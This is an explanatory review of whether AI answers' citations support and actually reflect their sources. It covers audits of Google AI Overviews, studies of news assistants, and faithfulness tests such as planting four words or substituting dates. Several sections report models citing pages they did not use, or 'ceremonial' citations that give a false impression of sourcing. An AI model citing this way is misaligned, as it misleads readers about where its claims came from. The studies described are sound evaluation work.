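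Citing credible pages does not ensure that they support the answer. The pages cited in the overviews scored higher for credibility on average than the first page of ordinary search results, which averaged 0.611, though slightly lower than the top three results. They still did not support one claim in nine.

### Oumi's test of whole answers

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times, checking whether each answer was correct and whether its links fully supported it. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. It repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

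The accuracy of Google's system rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, but the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

Oumi's figures don't show why. Gemini 3 may have answered more of the questions from its training data, with Google's system adding loosely related links. It may also have written longer answers, which contain more details that could lack support. Or Google may have changed its method of selecting links during those four months.

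In some of the wrong answers, the system had found a good page and misused it. Asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found the website that lists him as a member but answered that there was no record of his induction. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism site but named the Neuse instead of the Little River. A reader who opened either page could have caught the mistake. For the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 and cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, which would leave a reader who checked them unsure of the year.

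According to The Indian Express, Facebook was the second most cited source in the test and Reddit the fourth. Overviews cited Facebook in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones, so a Facebook link is at most a weak sign of error.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection is a good reason not to treat 91% as the accuracy of everyday overviews. OpenAI intended SimpleQA for models without internet access and built it from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so ordinary searches may well be easier.

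The objections are weaker against the change between rounds. Both rounds used the same benchmark, so its mistakes can't easily explain why support became less common. Errors in the answer key could have put some answers in the wrong group, but they would have to affect many answers to produce a rise from 37% to 56%.

Oumi's checking method is a more serious limitation. Its own AI model, HallOumi, judged the answers, and neither news account gives an error rate for it. Even a low error rate can fail many good answers, because one detail judged unsupported is enough to fail an answer. Suppose each answer contains seven claims and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims. It would then fail about 30% of the answers that deserved to pass. The same checker would affect both rounds, but if the second round's answers were longer, it would have more chances to make this mistake in that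 round.

Repeating a search can also produce a different answer, even seconds later. Xu and colleagues found that when the same query produced an overview on two different dates, the two overviews cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of comparisons. A single search is therefore poor evidence about how well overviews are supported.

The Indian Express also reports that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an overview. But Xu and colleagues found overviews for 13.7% of trending queries, and at that rate the figure would be about seven million an hour. Both estimates are unreliable because they assume that overviews are wrong as often for ordinary searches as for SimpleQA questions.

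### Why 11% and 56% can both be right

Xu and colleagues counted unsupported claims, while Oumi counted correct answers that weren't fully supported. A correct answer with a dozen supported claims and one unsupported claim adds very little to the first figure but counts in full towards the second.

Suppose that every overview contains 13 claims, which is about the average in the audit, and that each has an 11% chance of being unsupported regardless of the others. The chance that all 13 are supported is

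$0.89^{13} \approx 0.22$

Only about 22% of overviews would then be fully supported, even though 89% of claims are.

In the audit, the actual share of fully supported overviews was 41.9% (3,141 of 7,491). Part of the difference comes from length. At the same failure rate, an overview with four claims would have a 63% chance of being fully supported, so short overviews raise the share. Failures also seem to cluster in some overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support. If failures were independent and every overview had 13 claims, we would expect only one or two such overviews in the audit.

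Unsupported claims may cluster in the same overview for several reasons. If a weather page changes, every temperature in an overview can lose its support at once. The same happens if an overview takes most of its content from a video whose content the audit didn't include. Google may also retrieve a poor set of pages for some queries, which leaves several claims unsupported.

If 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, then 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. That is close to Oumi's 56%, though probably partly by coincidence, since the two tests used very different questions and Oumi's figure covers only correct answers. Still, Oumi's result doesn't require an unusually high failure rate for individual claims. If each answer made seven claims and each claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, 44% of answers would be fully supported, which is the share Oumi found among correct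 answers from Gemini 3.

The relevant figure depends on how someone uses the answer. For a person who needs one date from an overview, the risk that the cited pages don't support it is roughly 11%. A student who copies the whole overview into an essay, with its links, will more often than not include at least one claim they don't support.

### News answers from Gemini and its competitors

Much of the evidence comparing assistants comes from news organisations, which can check what an assistant attributes to them. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making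 1,600 queries in total.

In this test, researchers gave each tool an excerpt from an article and asked for its source. The results show whether a tool can find a page when the evidence is easy to locate, but not how often cited pages support an assistant's own claims. The researchers used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Even so, the tools often gave incorrect or speculative answers when they should have declined. Some invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites. Paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than free ones, and licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee correct citations.

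*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest comparison of how well sources support assistants' answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and 21 other media organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

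Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These problems include answers with no links, answers that credit an organisation without linking to it, and links to pages that don't support the claim. The 72% is therefore not comparable with the 11% of claims in AI Overviews that were unsupported.

Two problems account for much of Gemini's result. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to a specific page. In 54%, it made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as "according to Radio France" beside a link to another outlet or no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. In one answer to NPR, the American public broadcaster, Gemini attributed its main points to NPR sources, but none of its 11 links went to NPR.

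At least half of Gemini's answers with links also had a significant sourcing problem. Even if all the answers without links (42%) are among the 72% with such a problem, at least 30 percentage points must come from the 58% with links. In an answer about Elon Musk, for example, Gemini cited Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper the *Telegraph*. The video contained none of the information in the answer.

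The wording of the researchers' questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without finding its pages. People who don't name a preferred outlet might see this less often. The journalists also had a professional interest in how assistants credited their employers. But all four assistants received the same kind of request, and the other three did much better.

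The other assistants also had problems. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. One of the other six was a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that gave an impression of research but didn't support the claims.

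The EBU doesn't seem to have published a newer round of the study. It was still relying on the October 2025 results when it called for stronger rules on AI in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The German broadcaster DW's page on the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, says the participants are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

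Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research company, repeated the test on a smaller scale, with 60 queries each to Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports at least one significant problem in 46% of answers, almost the same as the EBU's 45%. The rate was 57% for Gemini, 55% for ChatGPT and 25% for Perplexity.

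The Polish study's overall figure of 27% for serious sourcing problems seems to leave out Gemini. The results table lists "no sources" instead of a percentage for Gemini, and 27% is roughly the average of ChatGPT's 38% and Perplexity's 17%. The EBU, whose overall figure was 31%, counted an answer without sources as a sourcing problem. If all of Gemini's Polish answers lacked sources and counted as failures, the Polish average would be about 52%.

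Gemini nevertheless had fewer serious accuracy problems than ChatGPT in the Polish test, with 17% of its answers affected compared with 32% of ChatGPT's. These percentages are rough because each assistant was tested on only 60 queries. An assistant that gives no sources can still be right more often than one that does, so the presence of links is a poor way to choose between them.

Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) describes an experiment by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec, with the exact address of at least one article for each. They returned 839 addresses, of which 311 led to an actual article. Only 142 addresses, or 17% of the total, led to an article that matched the chatbot's summary. Of the rest, 239 were incomplete and 140 didn't work. Futurism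 doesn't break these figures down by chatbot, so they don't show how Gemini compares.

Cited pages can also be false, as with the overview about eating rocks. In a trial that began in February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was investigating. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor. But it added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors across the chatbots in five months, but this count doesn't give an error rate without the number of questions asked.

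### Right answer, wrong passage

Tests of live products combine several possible failures, because the search may return poor pages or the product may leave out good links. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the web search by giving models the documents. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files, which average about 41 pages. About half the questions come with a single document and the rest with several. For each answer, the model must draw a box around the paragraph, table or picture that supports it.

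To decide which evidence was crucial, the researchers hid one element at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they marked the hidden element as crucial. They also discarded questions that a model could answer without any document.

The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy, gives credit only when both the answer and the evidence pass. The answer passes if a second AI model, acting as judge, rates it at least 4 out of 5. The evidence passes if the judge rates its relevance at least 4 out of 5, or if the tested model's boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements.

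| Model | Answer quality (out of 100) | Answer and evidence both good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

Answer quality is an average rating and the strict score is a share of questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give an exact rate of correct answers with bad evidence. Even so, the gaps are large enough to matter. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as the best Gemini model but passed the combined test less than a quarter as often. Readers who saw only the answers would have little idea which of the two models was better at showing where its answers came from.

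Slightly misplaced boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of each model's failures, while a wrong page or wrong element accounted for 35% to 52%. The rest were wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong* adds that the Gemini 3 models found the right page more than 87% of the time, compared with just under 58% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Layout also mattered, with even the best models scoring only about 63 points on newspapers and magazines, compared with 85 on academic and technical documents.

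Gemini's lead may be slightly inflated. Ma and colleagues built the questions from evidence collected with models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and related models may find that kind of evidence easy to recognise. One of the Qwen models in the table was also the main judge, but it scored low, so there is no sign that it favoured itself.

Gemini improved much more at marking evidence than at answering. On CiteVQA, answer quality rose by about four points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while the strict score rose by 29. But Oumi found that the links in Google's AI Overviews supported correct answers less often after the move to Gemini 3. Both results can be true because CiteVQA supplies the documents and requires the model to mark its evidence, while the links in AI Overviews also depend on Google's search and on how the product chooses which pages to show. A product may therefore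 have poor links even if its model is good at marking evidence. CiteVQA doesn't test whether a model used the passage it marked.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave four Qwen models only the relevant pages or the one relevant document, and answer quality rose by 2 to about 13 points. The researchers found the right material for the models, so the result shows the value of good retrieval. It doesn't show that a model answers better when it cites more accurately, although The Decoder concludes that good citations lead to better answers.

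FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, measures whether a model's answer stays within a supplied document or brings in outside knowledge. The Decoder reports that even Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 don't come close to reliable scores, but it gives no numbers. In its article on Oumi's test, The Decoder also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured a 38-percentage-point fall in hallucination rate from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, a model's hallucination rate doesn't show whether the links in a Google product support its answers. None of these audits and benchmarks includes Gemini 4, and Oumi's results are a reason not to assume that a new model with better answers also provides better links.

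## Does a supporting citation show that the model used the source?

A cited page can support a claim that the model produced from memory. To find out where a claim came from, researchers alter the pages and repeat the question. In tests on small open models, some citations moved to passages that had almost nothing to do with the claim, and some models repeated a remembered fact while citing pages that gave a different one. These tests can't show exactly how many ordinary citations misstate a claim's origin, and there seem to be no published tests of this kind on Gemini.

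### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement.

A faithful citation and a post-rationalised one can look identical, as in the two "1931" answers that link to the council page. In Wallat and colleagues' example, a model gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The citation looks the same whether the answer came from the document or from the model's training. The difference is visible only in a clumsier case, where the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

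Whether a model used its source or answered from memory hardly matters for the capital of Germany, but it matters more when the model's memory is out of date. Suppose a tax threshold changed last month, and the search returns one page with the new figure and several with the old one. A model that answers from memory will give the old figure and can easily find a page to cite. That page does support the answer, but the model has ignored the one with the new figure.

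The definition leaves some cases unclear, because a model can draw on its memory and a page at once. Wallat and colleagues admit that it is somewhat abstract and propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or use other evidence, which may include its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change either. The planting test is based on the second condition, and the substitution test is close to the first.

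Wallat and colleagues also call links unfaithful by design if a system adds them after writing the answer. This goes slightly too far, since the matching step may happen to choose a page that the model used.

### The planting test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The test has four steps:

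1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one of these sentences and adds them to the end of a passage that the answer didn't cite. It picks the four words with the most characters.
3. The model answers the question again, with the same instructions and the same passages apart from the four added words.
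4. The program finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On the second run, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

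A citation might also move for reasons unrelated to the added words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a control, the same input without those words. For a passage that the answer hadn't cited, the control rate is zero because removing the four words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. They could therefore attribute every moved citation to the added words. In a second version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the words there. This required new control runs, in which the four models in the study cited the replacement passage without the planted words in 17 of 7,625 cases.

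| Question set | Claims tested | Moved to an uncited passage from the same search | Moved to a passage from a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The percentages are attributable rates, meaning the control rate has already been subtracted. Across the first three sets, which use passages from Wikipedia, the citation moves for about one claim in eight. RAGTruth uses other web text and produces longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference explains its much lower rate. A rate from a single set of questions shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

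The control mattered most in a third version, which planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The altered passage was cited anywhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it was cited in 100% of cases, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model was already citing. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the planted words accounted for the citation moving to the altered passage in 11% to 20% of cases.

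Wallat and colleagues had devised the original planting test without such a control. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The 55% is hard to interpret for the reason Khan and Bhuyan found. The missing control is less likely to explain the 57%, because the control rate should be close to zero for documents the model had left uncited. The two studies used different models, instructions and ways of choosing the planted words, and any of these differences could explain the gap between 57% and 14%.

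### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. During this training, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model when the answer is correct. R-Search's training also rewards steps in its search. None of the three agents gets a reward for citing the passage it used.

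The training brought no measurable improvement. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations moved for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of claims, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The only clear difference was a worse result on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 5.9% and the original model's was 2.9%.

The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. That is half the original rate on Natural Questions, so the experiment may have missed a smaller benefit. The agents had learned to run several searches of their own, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer in one go. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit when the agents do their own searching.

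### Does a moved citation prove that the first one was unfaithful?

Khan and Bhuyan call about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions unfaithful. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because they draw a conclusion about the first citation from observing the second.

In the Joker example, the model may have taken its first answer from the article about Ledger and cited it faithfully. On the second run, it may have taken the answer from the same article, after which a separate step attached the citation to the cartoon summary because of the matching words. The second citation would then be unfaithful. The test shows that four words can redirect a citation, but it does not show why the model cited the Ledger article on the first run.

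Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which the model treated the planted words as evidence. It may have done so because the altered passage does contain words from the claim, and the instructions told the model to answer only from the passages. In the Joker example, the cartoon summary mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a generous reader could take as an unfinished statement of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this reading applies.

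The citation moved less often on all four sets when the words were planted in passages from a different question, which suggests that a passage's subject has some effect on whether the model cites it. The charitable reading is harder to defend in this version because the planted words have less to connect with, yet the citation still moved for 10.8% of claims on Natural Questions. The program always planted the words at the end of the passage, so part of the effect may come from their position.

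The test can miss unfaithful citations too. If a model answers from memory and then picks the passage that best supports its answer, the four stray words would not change its citation, which would pass the test despite being post-rationalised. The 14% therefore measures how often a few matching words are enough to make the model cite a passage, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

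### The substitution test

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer changed when a fact in the passages it was given changed. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. A program replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and the model answered the question again. If the new answer contained the false number, they concluded that the model had used the passages. If it contained the original number, which was no longer in any passage, they concluded that the model had used its memory. They set aside answers that contained neither.

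One model was asked when the first iPhone came out and read passages with an altered year. It replied that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967, so it had used the passages. Another question led to the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, and the passages gave the year as 1952. The model still wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of the passages.

The main experiment used 800 questions from ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, with five passages for each. The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model from Meta. The B in the model names stands for billions of parameters.

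| Model | Claims that kept the original number | Of those, share with a citation | Claims that followed the altered pages, share with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The most important result, in the last two columns, is that the four models above 1.5B cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims taken from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from a citation whether the model took the claim from the passages or from memory. The two smallest models cited much less often in both cases, most likely because they were worse at following the citation format.

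These citations were wrong because the program had removed the original number from every passage. None of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory cited a passage containing the number in the claim. In everyday use, where the pages are unaltered, many such citations would look correct.

Larger Qwen models tended to rely on memory more often, though the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models are uncertain. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory nearly twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, and more often than the 14B Qwen model.

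### How much the result depends on the false number

The rates in the table come from tests that shifted a year by 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger shifts with two of the models.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If a page says that Apple released the iPhone in the nineteenth century, a model has good reason to ignore it. The test correctly counts the model's answer as coming from memory, but this is little evidence of how the model treats a page with a plausible date. Abbas and colleagues accept this and say they are measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change gives the most relevant figures because it leaves the model the least reason to distrust the page.

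Even then, a repeated number doesn't prove that the model's first citation was unfaithful. The model may have used the page the first time and relied on memory only when the altered page looked wrong. Wallat and colleagues' first condition explicitly allows this. A model may also answer from memory when the page matches it but follow the page when the two differ. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. Nobody knows how many of those 191 answers had come from memory before the alteration.

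Some answers fit neither category. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number, added the one it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. No other model did this in more than 1% of cases. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as based on the passages, because the model did report what it had read. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. A more capable model would probably detect the alteration more often, which would make its results harder to interpret.

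The result also depends on small details of the procedure. In an early version, the program changed the text of each passage but not its title, so "2016" could still appear in the heading above a passage that now gave 2029. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also rose from 5.4% when the model was shown no example answers to 12.6% when it was shown four. The number of passages made no clear difference.

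The method covers only claims with a suitable number. About 70% of answers to the ASQA questions had one, compared with 16.5% of answers to the ELI5 questions, which are open and need an explanation. The method therefore does not cover most of what an assistant writes about causes, opinions or advice.

### Removing a source

A third approach is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that removes each of ten retrieved documents in turn and scores how much the wording and citations change. In its one worked example, Qwen2.5-3B was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One cited document had only a weak influence on the answer, and seven uncited documents had more influence than it did.

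This example is weaker evidence than it seems. The system counts a document as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so about half of the documents will usually qualify, however small their effects. Since the model could cite only two documents, some uncited ones were almost certain to count as influential. Faizan and Alharthi left the removal step out of their full run of 7,405 questions because of its cost, so they have no overall rate.

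Removal also has a basic weakness as a test of where a claim came from. If five passages give the same year, removing one leaves the year in the other four, so the answer will stay the same whether the model read the year or remembered it. Abbas and colleagues tried several removal methods on their own data, and all of them were poor at separating claims the model had read from claims it had remembered.

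### Why support checkers miss the problem

Most automatic citation checks determine whether a passage supports a claim, as the audit of AI Overviews did. Abbas and colleagues tested whether one such checker, DeBERTa, could also identify claims made from memory. DeBERTa is a much smaller language model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

They scored the checker by AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as less well supported than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect checker would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Across the six models, the checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55, which is no better than chance. Three other checkers did little better.

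The researchers say this happens because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary citations well, but not this experiment, where the altered passages contradicted the claims. The model wrote 1977 and the cited passage gave 1952, so a competent checker should have noticed. Yet when the researchers restricted the check to the cited passages, Qwen2.5-7B's claims from memory received a higher average support score (0.33) than its claims from the passages (0.21). The checkers failed to judge support correctly, probably because they respond more to the general subject of a passage than to a single changed number.

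A better checker might therefore do well in this experiment. It still couldn't detect an ordinary post-rationalised citation, whatever the test scores. By definition, the page cited supports the claim, so there is no mismatch to find. A support checker is useful for finding citations that don't support their claims, but passing the check is not evidence that the model used the page.

### Why most flags would be wrong

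The best detectors in the study compared the model's predictions with and without the passages. If a model already gives "1977" a high probability without the passages, it is more likely to have answered from memory. This comparison scored an average of 0.79 on the same scale when it was made at the exact number being checked. It requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and the researchers specified which number to examine. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the detector had to select from all the numbers in the answer.

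Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 cited claims and 80 of them come from memory, roughly the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. A detector catches 70% of those 80, which is 56 claims. It also wrongly flags 25% of the other 920, which is 230 claims. The share of flags that are right is

$\frac{56}{56 + 230} \approx 0.20$

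Only about one flag in five would be correct, and the detector would still miss 24 of the claims that came from memory. If half of the 1,000 claims came from memory, about three in four of the same detector's flags would be correct. The low base rate is therefore as much of a problem as the quality of the detector.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed claim, at least half of the flags must be right before flagging does more good than harm. No detector reached that level on any of the six models, and the best result was 45%. But a false alarm may only lead a reader to check a sound citation, while a missed claim leaves a misleading one in place. In the example above, flagging would do more good than harm once a miss was slightly more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

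This kind of detector measures what the model already knew, not whether it used the source. A model can know a date and still take it from the source. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at claims that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, the detector's score fell to 0.65.

### How a model decides to cite

The results of the planting and substitution tests are less surprising if answering and citing are partly separate processes inside a model. *How Do LLMs Cite?*, which reported that strengthening certain internal components restored missing citations, also traced how the decision to cite develops as Llama-3.1-8B writes.

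The researchers gave the model the same question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If copying the signals from a component made the model more or less likely to open a citation bracket, that component helped determine whether the model opened one.

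One document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question asked for the capital of Uganda. The model processes text in successive stages called layers. Early on, it seems to detect that "Uganda" appears in both the document and the question. Components in the middle layers pass this information on. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, although no single component could restore most of it. In the late layers, the accumulated signals make the model more likely to write a citation bracket than a full stop.

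If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the internal signal at the answer word, "Kampala", should have been among the strongest influences on citing, but it was not. The researchers conclude that citing can happen in parallel with answering and rely on shallow cues, mainly a name that appears in both places. This fits the Joker example, where a few words containing a name were enough to attract the citation.

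The evidence is suggestive but limited. It comes from one model with a single short document, and the researchers didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show how far answering and citing overlap. Their documents also make it hard to tell whether the model understood the text or only matched the name, because the document about Uganda also answered the question. A stronger test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. When the researchers boosted the same components on questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components therefore matter beyond the simple case, but boosting them is clearly not enough to make the model choose its sources well.

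### What is known about Gemini and other large models

No research preprint seems to report a planting or substitution test of Gemini's citations, so applying any of these percentages to Gemini would be a guess. The recent tests cover open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Command R+, although much larger, dates from 2024. Abbas and colleagues suspect that larger models rely on memory more often, but haven't tested any above 14 billion parameters.

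The closest result for a Gemini model comes from *ClashEval*, in which Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models questions along with documents whose answers they had altered, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When Gemini 1.5 Flash's memory was right and the document was wrong, it answered from the document in 49% of cases and from memory in 39%. When the document was right and its memory was wrong, it answered from the document in 86% of cases and from memory in 7%. So Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes answered from memory even when a document in its input contradicted that answer. But the test didn't involve citations, and the 39% is not comparable with the rates for Qwen and Llama, because those rates include claims that the models may not have had in memory.

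*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) provides some evidence about which pages a more recent commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, cites. Selvam and Ghosh let the model search the web and found pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact. They prepared two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and the other with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again with each version. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer on average, while the total number of citations didn't increase. In one pair about passport rules, the page received no citations as prose and three or four with headings and lists.

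Since the two versions contained the same facts, the number of citations a page receives seems to depend partly on its layout. The extra citations may still be faithful, because a clear layout may also lead the model to use the page more. Selvam and Ghosh measured only the visible citations. They also found that 15% of decisions about whether to cite a page changed when GPT-5.4 answered again from the same input.

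That last result complicates running the planting test on a commercial assistant. Khan and Bhuyan could assume that a citation would stay the same unless they changed something. With a model that varies its answers, some citations will change anyway, so a tester would need to repeat each question many times, both with and without the planted words.

Otherwise, testing a Gemini model on supplied documents is fairly easy. A developer can put passages in the prompt, change a date or add four words, and compare the answers without seeing inside the model. Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study on free computing services. Testing Google's finished products is harder because outsiders can't edit the search results, and the citation record for a web answer doesn't include the passages the model read. Google could run such a test on its own systems.

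## Do citations make readers and models too ready to believe a claim?

Links seem to make readers slightly more willing to trust an answer, though readers seldom open them. In one experiment, trust ratings rose a little when answers came with citations. On a public test site, users tended to prefer answers with more citations, whether or not the cited pages supported the claims. Models don't always become more trusting. In the largest experiment, a made-up reference made some models more doubtful: all seven got more true claims wrong, but three of them got fewer false claims wrong. The common summary that citations make models hallucinate more leaves out this effect.

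### How much links add to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject they liked. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Each participant was randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. The citations were numbers in brackets that showed a web address only when the participant moved the mouse over them. Some participants saw addresses that Google had returned for the text of the answer, while others saw addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

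The website added the citations after GPT-4 had written the answer, so they couldn't have improved it. Even so, average trust rose from 7.73 without citations to 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance. The rise of about 0.4 points is less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings, and about as large as the difference between factual and other questions.

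Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones, so they raised trust by only about 0.13. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The analysis also seems to treat some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, and this makes every difference look more certain than it is.

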